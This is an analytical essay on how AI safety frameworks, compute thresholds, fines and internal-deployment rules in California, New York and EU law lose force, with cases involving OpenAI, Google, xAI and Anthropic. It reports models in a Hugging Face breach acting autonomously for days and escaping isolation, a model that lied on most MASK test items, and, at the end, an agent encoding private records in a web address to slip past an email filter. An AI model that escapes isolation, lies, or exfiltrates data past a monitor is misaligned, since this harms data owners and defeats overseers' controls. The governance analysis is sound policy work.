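The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the company's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which can adopt whatever plan they like and change it as needed, so long as they don't violate it or lie about it. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

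OpenAI's reading has some merit. The framework calls its lists "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and tells staff to start with the plausible ways a risk could lead to harm, then choose safeguards that address them. If a model must be both good at hacking and able to act alone for long periods to sabotage the company, safeguards against that danger would add little protection when a model has only the first ability.

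The rest of the document makes this reading harder to accept. In a separate table, the entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The only stated condition is a High or Critical rating, though OpenAI could reply that the whole entry applies only once a model has long-range autonomy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company could make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. So if GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone for long, the natural place to argue this, with evidence, was a Safeguards Report, and the limitation wasn't an obvious reason to skip the report.

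That evidence would have been thin. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. The card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This falls short of the framework's definition, since working for a long time on an assigned task isn't the same as running a severe attack unaided. Still, OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, yet assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't reliably measure it.

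The second condition matters a good deal for protective force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hacking tests catch 90 percent of the models they should and the substitute tests for autonomy catch 60 percent. If the tests' errors are independent, a safeguard that requires both findings will trigger for only 54 percent of the models that have both abilities.

Drift describes this case poorly, because the rule had not fallen behind events. A model had just reached the level it was written for. Conversion is harder to prove than it looks, because no earlier model had reached High for hacking, so OpenAI had no earlier practice to depart from. The best outside evidence of how people first understood the rule is an April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. But this was a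 passing remark, and it might have left out a second condition even if its author had noticed one.

The critics have the better argument about the wording, and if the text is as clear as they think, OpenAI breached it. If the text is ambiguous, this is close to conversion, because the company that applies the rule chose the narrower duty just as the broader one would have become a burden. A fair reading is the least likely of the three explanations, though the drafters may have meant what OpenAI later said they meant.

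The argument from autonomy did not hold up for long. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models involved in July's Hugging Face breach had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Even on OpenAI's reading, both conditions seemed to be met.

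Critics also thought that these models had reached the Critical level, and again the wording left room for dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought a plain reading covered the breach but conceded that the flaws might not have been severe enough, for instance if none gave the attacker deep control of an operating system. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and this route doesn't mention severity levels.

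OpenAI had promised its clarification in February, but in August eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing the next version of the framework. A new text that spelled out the second condition would be displacement. It would put the narrower duty on record but also give outsiders something definite to object to. For at least six months, OpenAI benefited from its reading of the existing text without changing a word of it, the kind of control over timing that Capoccia describes.

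### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the duty to test again

On 12 February, a week after the Codex release, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode meant for harder reasoning. The main account of the dispute that followed is Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which is a critic in all of these cases.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked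 again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update, with its own model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

The large jump in the score is weaker evidence than it seems. Gallagher compares the updated mode with the ordinary model rather than with the previous version of Deep Think, so some of the difference may come from the mode itself rather than the update. ARC-AGI-2 also consists of visual puzzles, and a model that gets much better at them may or may not have become better at helping someone build a weapon. That uncertainty is a good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests again, which is presumably why the commitment refers to performance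 in general.

If Google's initial answer was accurate and Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the company was treating "model update" as if it meant a new underlying model, so that a large gain from a better way of running the old one wouldn't count. This would be conversion by a narrow reading, and not a very natural one, because the quoted words concern how much performance increased. The equivalent passage in OpenAI's framework leaves less room for this reading, because it covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, as well as incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains.

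If Gallagher's inference is right, the first answer was wrong, the old evaluations were of a different model, and relying on them alone would have breached the commitment. But Google says it did more testing. The Midas Project asked about publication, while the commitment as quoted requires evaluation, so a company that ran proper tests before launch and kept the results private would have met it.

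Google's first answer fits conversion, and its second fits compliance if the additional tests were adequate and came before launch. Nobody outside the company could check whether they were, so the case remains unresolved. For about a week, users may have had a new frontier model with no published account of its risks.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Under that version, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when pressured to.

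One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, the company justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This defense has some merit, since MASK tests what a model tells people, and a programmer who wants a function fixed may not care much whether the model would lie about a company's finances. Gallagher replies that the limit was meant to guard against losing control of a model, and that this danger is arguably greater when the model acts as an agent. A chatbot's lies can mislead its user, but a coding agent that lies about what it has done could leave a hidden fault in software that other people depend on.

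Even if xAI was right about the risk, its argument supports a different rule from the one it published. The limit, as Gallagher reports it, has no exception for coding models, and xAI could have written one the week before, when it presumably knew the release was coming. This looks like a plain breach. Drift can hardly explain it, because very little in the world could have changed in seven days. It is also a poor example of conversion, because "more than 50 percent" leaves almost nothing to reinterpret and the company had to add an exception that was not in the text.

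The precision helped outsiders because anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 and see the problem, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how to read two columns of a table. But it didn't lead xAI to withhold the model, and a precise limit can also be a poor one. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. That model complied with the rule while lying in nearly half of the test cases, so the limit was weak from the day xAI adopted it.

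### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead.

Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic then had a detailed policy that it followed voluntarily and a vaguer one that California could enforce. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked the company against the vaguer policy would probably find that it complied, because the policy was easy to comply with.

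Anthropic clearly added a new rule beside an old one. Layering also requires that the addition changed how the old rule worked, which is less certain here. The Responsible Scaling Policy kept its wording and remained voluntary, but the new framework took on the legal role that the policy might have had. If Anthropic would otherwise have submitted the policy to California, then the new framework kept a set of detailed promises from becoming legal duties, and the change can fairly be called layering.

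But Anthropic might instead have cut the older policy down before submitting it, since a company that expects the state to enforce every sentence has a reason to promise less. If so, the separate document allowed a more ambitious voluntary policy to survive, at least for a while. Nobody can observe which of these would have happened, and drift is hard to prove for the same reason.

The separation mattered more in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped its commitment to pause. This was displacement, since the company openly changed the text. California had no say over a promise that many people regarded as the policy's core, because the legal duty was attached to the other document. Submitting the older policy might not have given the state much more say. Johnston's description of SB 53 implies that the law holds companies to their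 current plan but lets them change it, so the policy's commitments would have been legal duties only for as long as Anthropic chose to keep them.

OpenAI now has two documents as well, but having a second document isn't enough to count as layering. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's controls. It may add something on that subject, since the Preparedness Framework treats long-range autonomy as a research area rather than one of its main categories. It would count as layering if OpenAI began to rely on the newer document when deciding what the older one requires, for example by treating an assessment under one as a substitute for a Safeguards Report under the other.

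## Fixed numbers: compute, revenue and penalty thresholds

Numbers are harder to reinterpret than words, as xAI's trouble with its limit on lying showed. The main AI laws use them to determine which models and companies have duties and how large the penalties for violations can be. But numbers are also prone to interval freezing, and in AI the quantities they measure can change several-fold in a year.

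### The figures in current law

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's yearly revenue | No minimum | More than $500 million for the full duties | More than $500 million for the full duties |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

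EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has the heaviest duties in the AI Act, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines.

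The California figures are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The two states define a frontier model in the same words. Both count the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

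The American threshold predates both laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set it at 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to report to the federal government. The order is no longer in force, but CSIS notes that most state bills still use its threshold as a reference point and that the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark.

### How a compute line loses force

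Better algorithms and better data reduce the amount of computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Say the amount falls by a factor *g* each year. A capability that needed *C* FLOP when legislators adopted the rule needs *C*/*g* a year later, *C*/*g*² after two years, and after *t* years

*C* / *g*ᵗ

To find out when the capability drops below some line *L*, set this equal to *L* and solve for *t*:

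*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*)

With *g* = 3, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at adoption falls below 10²⁵ after log(10)/log(3) years, or about 2.1. By then a developer could build the same model without reaching even the EU's line. (A capability that sat exactly on the American line would have slipped under that one immediately.)

The value of 3 comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and its data ended before the first reasoning models were released.

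Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to deal with the problem that models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, which makes it useless for long comparisons. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training compute in this way:

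capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is the average for three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore cut compute each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6, and keep the same capability.

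The amount of erosion depends heavily on *k*. Its full range runs from 1, which would mean no erosion, to 50. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. The same work also suggests how much capability a developer could gain while staying just under a compute threshold. At constant compute, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, so at that rate, slightly less than two years of better algorithms and data would produce the same gain.

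MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. It picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. By this estimate, the compute needed fell each year from 2023 to 2025 by a median factor of 16 across capability levels and a weighted average of about 60. Each line passes through only a few models, so one odd pair can distort it badly. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

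Anson Ho, who led the benchmark study, reviewed all of these estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including improvements made after pretraining, was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He added that his guess might change for trivial reasons. It is still the best single figure for the formula, because it accounts for the other estimates and their faults.

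| Yearly factor *g* | Source of the figure | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3 | The 2024 study, rounded | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |

The uncertainty about *g* is enormous, but the time a given fall in compute takes depends on the logarithm of *g*, so a 25-fold spread in *g* becomes a less than sixfold spread in the time. Even at the slow end, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in little more than three years, about the time between Biden's order and the start of New York's law, both of which use the figure 10²⁶. At the best guess, it will have fallen about a thousandfold over that period.

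Some estimates are lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take almost five years. But this estimate holds data and model size fixed, and a developer trying to do more under a compute threshold can change both.

More seriously, *g* may not be a steady yearly factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and finds that the gain in efficiency depends on scale. The gain could be as little as 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, but extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives more than 20,000-fold. The move to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale), and most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the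 amount of text it learns from. In one breakdown, only 2.6-fold of the total 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale.

If that is right, much of what looks like steady progress came from companies applying two good ideas at ever larger scale. The compute needed for a *fixed* capability might drop sharply when a new idea arrives and hardly change in between. If the only improvements were those that don't depend on scale, the compute needed would fall by about 9 percent a year and take about 25 years to fall tenfold.

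The erosion is probably faster than that. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The compute needed for a given capability also kept falling quickly between 2023 and 2025, after developers had adopted both ideas. Better training data probably explains much of that decline.

### Too loose and too strict at once

Companies are spending more even as each capability gets cheaper. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the largest have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If that growth continued until 2030, the biggest models would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's, and the American threshold would be far below the frontier.

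A fixed compute threshold therefore covers models further and further from the frontier, while models just below it become more capable each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) projects the second trend forward. Regulators first have to lower the threshold to keep catching dangerous models. Later, developers can train such models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably stop working.

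Whether it is a failure for more models to cross the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators wanted to cover every model above a certain level of danger, most of the additional models should be covered, and the only failure is missing dangerous models that fall below the threshold. If they wanted to burden only the leading developers, covering the additional models is also a failure. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

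In SB 53's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also accepted that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, in which case "additional legislation may be needed at that time." So they foresaw the drift and left it to a later legislature, which would have to get a new bill past every veto point.

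No single new number can fix both problems. Raising the threshold would exempt companies that have fallen behind the frontier, along with any dangerous models they have, while lowering it would cover those models and many harmless ones. The number of dangerous models covered can also rise while the share of the danger covered falls. Suppose a law first covers all three dangerous models in existence, and a few years later covers 20 while another 20 dangerous models are below the threshold. The law now covers almost seven times as many dangerous models, but if they are all equally dangerous, the share of the danger it covers has fallen from 100 percent to 50 percent.

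### Counting the models above the lines

CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI placed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's 10²⁵ threshold covered roughly six times as many models as the American threshold of 10²⁶.

These counts are estimates, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and a model that nobody can estimate may not appear at all. The count of three is probably too low. It includes nothing from Anthropic, yet Anthropic published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53, which suggests that the company considers itself covered. It also spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. (The law does also cover a company that has merely started training a model that large.)

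By contrast, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs and that no model exceeds it, although it also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. The claim about models conflicts with both Epoch AI's figures and the international report, and is very likely wrong. Still, the conflict shows that well-informed outsiders could disagree about whether a law's main threshold applied to any existing model.

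If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 17 months. If the developers of those fifteen models all kept up that pace, each would have a successor above the American threshold by the end of 2027. This rough projection is on the high side, since fivefold is the pace of the largest runs and many developers can't afford it.

### What training compute leaves out

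The legal count covers the computation used to make a model but not the computation used to run it, which has become a major source of ability. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and more time often produces a better result. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did about as well on difficult science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. On such a test, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match an ordinary model that is well over the American threshold.

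Users can also add this kind of computation after release. Government testers, for example, let GPT-5.3-Codex work on hacking tasks for tens of hours. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

The laws do count compute used for reinforcement learning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both name reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The recital to the EU Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts all activities meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. But a unit of compute may improve a model more during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, which would make the combined total a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

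GPT-5 is the best example. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. GPT-5 was still much more capable. GPT-4.5 is on the list of models above 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 isn't, so GPT-5 may well have been below the threshold. OpenAI didn't avoid any duty under SB 53 this way, because GPT-5 came out before the law took effect. But the law now requires a company to publish a risk report for a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

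Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a wider gap between training compute and ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If that ratio held for a frontier model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the small copy would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the American and European thresholds. The ratio may not hold, because DistilBERT was a far simpler kind of model.

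The EU has partly closed this gap. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used for the original model counts toward whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. This is easiest to apply when a company distills its own model, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs may not know how much compute the rival used.

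New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Legislators later removed this provision, and CSIS thinks they did so because some other technique might produce small, powerful models that it would miss. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the law now has no provision for distillation, and California's has none either. Both laws count later changes that a developer makes to an existing model, but it is doubtful that a new, smaller model trained on the old one's answers is such a change.

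### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a regulator needs a quick way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that compute is the best one available. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Counting operations is also much cheaper than running capability evaluations on every model. Defenders don't usually claim that compute measures danger, and the EU recital calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities."

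Within a family of models built to one recipe, capability rises quite regularly with the logarithm of compute, so a compute threshold sorts models reasonably well when it is adopted. Under SB 53, California wants any revised definition to be one that developers can apply to themselves early, that is simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on verification, because outsiders know little about actual training runs.

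Defenders can also use the erosion formula to argue that the compute threshold provides a warning period. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, which are well above the threshold. If a dangerous ability first appears at 10²⁷ FLOP and *g* is 10, it takes a year before anyone can reproduce it below 10²⁶. During that year, every developer with the ability is above the threshold, and the public can learn about the danger from their reports. The warning period gets longer as training runs grow. Distillation doesn't remove it entirely, because somebody has to train the large model first. But the argument fails for abilities that come from better training methods on a smaller model, as GPT-5's did.

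A first filter also needs a second step to correct its mistakes, and not all of the laws have one. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Mistakes in both directions can therefore be corrected, at least on paper. California and New York have no such step, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside their definition however dangerous it is. In 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, he warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted.

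It is also worse for SB 53 to miss a dangerous model than to cover a harmless one, because people outside the company may never learn of the risk. The developer of a harmless model would only have to write some unnecessary documents. This is an argument for a lower compute line. The $500 million revenue floor weakens the usual objection that a lower line would burden small companies, since it already spares them the heaviest duties.

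### Fines and revenue floors

A fine with a fixed maximum deters less as the company paying it grows. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026. The $1 million maximum fine in California's SB 53 equaled about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in August 2025, shortly before Newsom signed the bill, and about 13 minutes a year later. Anthropic's yearly revenue grew even faster, from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, so the same fine fell from 0.1 percent of that revenue to less than 0.004 percent in fifteen months.

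Deterrence depends on what a company stands to gain by breaking the rule, and revenue is only a rough guide to that. But the gap between revenue and the fine is so large that a rough guide is enough. OpenAI takes in about $110 million a day. If delaying a release by one day cost it 1 percent of that, the delay would cost more than California's largest fine for a single violation. Gallagher also argues that the maximum fine does little to deter companies of this size.

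Several things could make the real penalty higher. One episode may involve several violations, such as failing to follow the framework and then making a false statement about it. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, which a company that sells to banks and governments may fear more than the fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also mentions a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for operating in New York without filing the required disclosure.

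Drift explains only part of the weakness, because legislators in California and New York also openly amended the text to cut the maximum fines by a factor of ten. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million before SB 53 passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million under amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The growth of OpenAI's revenue then reduced California's maximum fine, as a share of that revenue, by a further factor of three in a single year.

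The EU's maximum penalty doesn't drift in this way because it is mostly a percentage of turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, 3 percent is $1.2 billion. The fixed alternative of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it is the higher amount.

Unlike the fines, the revenue floor becomes stricter over time. As prices rise and the industry grows, more developers pass $500 million, so the full duties apply to more companies without any new vote. Inflation also gradually allows smaller disasters to meet the $1 billion property-damage threshold that both states use to define a catastrophe.

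But the floor can miss a dangerous developer, because revenue measures commercial success rather than what a model can do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A firm that belongs to a large technology group would pass the floor, since affiliates' revenue counts, but an independent one might not. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but doesn't sell anything yet would also fall below it.

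The revenue floor also takes effect late, because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that grew ninefold in a year, as Anthropic did in 2025, could start January with annualized revenue of $200 million and end December at $1.8 billion. Even if it took in more than $500 million over those twelve months, it would have no duty to publish a safety framework until the following January.

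## Fixed categories: deployment, permitted use and human review

Legislators and companies also attach duties to categories, such as models that a company has "deployed", uses that it permits, or decisions that a human has reviewed. When such a category changes while the rule stays the same, the result is categorical freezing. This is harder to notice than the erosion of a number like the $7.25 minimum wage, whose buying power anyone can look up, because no index tracks how much of the danger "deployment" still covers.

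### Models at work before release

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model, which includes a summary of catastrophic risks, until it deploys the model.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this kind of trigger to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins when outsiders use it.

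AI companies use models internally well before they sell them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic also used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release. The paper also cites a May 2026 METR estimate that the best internal models were, on average, about two months ahead of the best public ones.

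A model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release, even if the lead is only two months. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may also let it change code, start training runs and use other AI systems. An ordinary customer's chatbot can't do any of these things on the company's servers.

Some of this gap existed from the start. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act, so legislators could have known that companies used models internally first. The gap has since widened through drift, because those internal models now do more work. Around the time SB 53 took effect, Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. As companies hand more work to unreleased models, more of the danger arises before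 deployment, and a rule that starts at deployment covers a smaller share of it.

### Three rules on internal use

California's legislators anticipated some of the problem. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risk every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company specifies.

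As Kwon and Casper point out, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly identical provisions, defines extensive use. Suppose ten researchers try a new model in January, an agent built on it starts running experiments overnight in February, and the whole engineering staff adopts it in March. The company could plausibly date extensive use to any of the three months. State officials receive only a summary, without the underlying test data, and cannot independently check it. The public never sees these summaries because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law.

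California's law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a realized catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to elicit such behavior. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking a hacking test, and it is debatable whether escaping from isolation counts as deception. The break-in, one of the most serious known accidents from internal use, may therefore not have been reportable.

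The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act covers an AI *system* once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use, according to the definition Mishcon de Reya reproduces. But the Act covers a general-purpose *model* only once a company places it on the market, which normally means supplying it to someone in the course of business. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before either step, according to AGORA's copy of the text.

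Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but finds one argument for coverage more persuasive than the others. On this argument, a company has to build a model into a system with tools and permissions to get useful work out of it, and using that system inside the EU puts the system into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model that its developer builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. The duties for models would then apply even if no customer had ever used the model.

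The same recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. In the text from Mishcon de Reya, the next sentence makes models with systemic risk "always" subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also extends the duties to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. The duties could well cover an agent that writes training code for the next commercial model. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create duties by itself, so this argument is weaker than one based on an explicit article.

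Whether the Act applies also depends on where people use the internal agent and its output. If staff in a company's Paris office use the agent, the company is using it in the EU. If only the California staff use it and send their research results to Paris, Pistillo thinks the Act might still apply, because it covers systems whose output people use in the EU. If the finished successor is the first thing the company sends to the EU, the company may have no duty under the Act for the internal model.

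Kwon and Casper are more confident that the Act covers most internal systems, but they expect European regulators to receive little about these systems beyond a high-level description of the company's procedures. A company must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities when it places the model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

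Anthropic's written commitments go furthest. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models, as well as internal ones that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must include any internal model Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

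The 30 days run from the company's determination, not from first use. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company makes its determination on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May, three months after the exposure began. Because the policy is voluntary, nobody outside the company can make it reach a determination sooner. The trigger for internal models also omits chemical and biological weapons, which the trigger for released models includes.

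| | What brings in internal use | Who judges first | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Extensive" use for safeguard reviews; any internal risk assessment for summaries | The developer | A confidential summary, for state officials |
| EU AI Act | Probably, building the model into a system used in the EU | The developer, subject to regulators and courts | A general description; perhaps a detailed report for regulators |
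| Anthropic's policy | A finding of significantly greater risk | Anthropic | A public report, with redactions |

All three rules also work poorly for models that change gradually. A company may keep training an internal model on its own code and give it new tools every week, with no release date to prompt a new assessment. Under the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties, a company must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for safety has been "materially undermined". In a hypothetical case where each of 20 weekly changes makes a model 3 percent better at some dangerous task, no single change looks material, but together they make it about 80 percent better.

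### Usage policies and agents

A usage policy usually binds customers, so it wouldn't stop a company's own staff from misusing an unreleased model. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt internal usage policies that bind everyone, including the chief executive, once AI can automate the work of large research teams. Usage policies for customers are also under strain.

Companies wrote the first usage policies with chatbots in mind. A person typed a request, the model answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. A company could forbid requests for help with a weapon, for instance, and judge most cases by reading the conversation. An agent, by contrast, may work for hours before anyone looks at the result.

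*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent send email, query a database and browse the web, and uses a filter to check outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent takes private records from the database, encodes them in a web address and opens that address in its browser, so the data leave the company without passing through the email filter.

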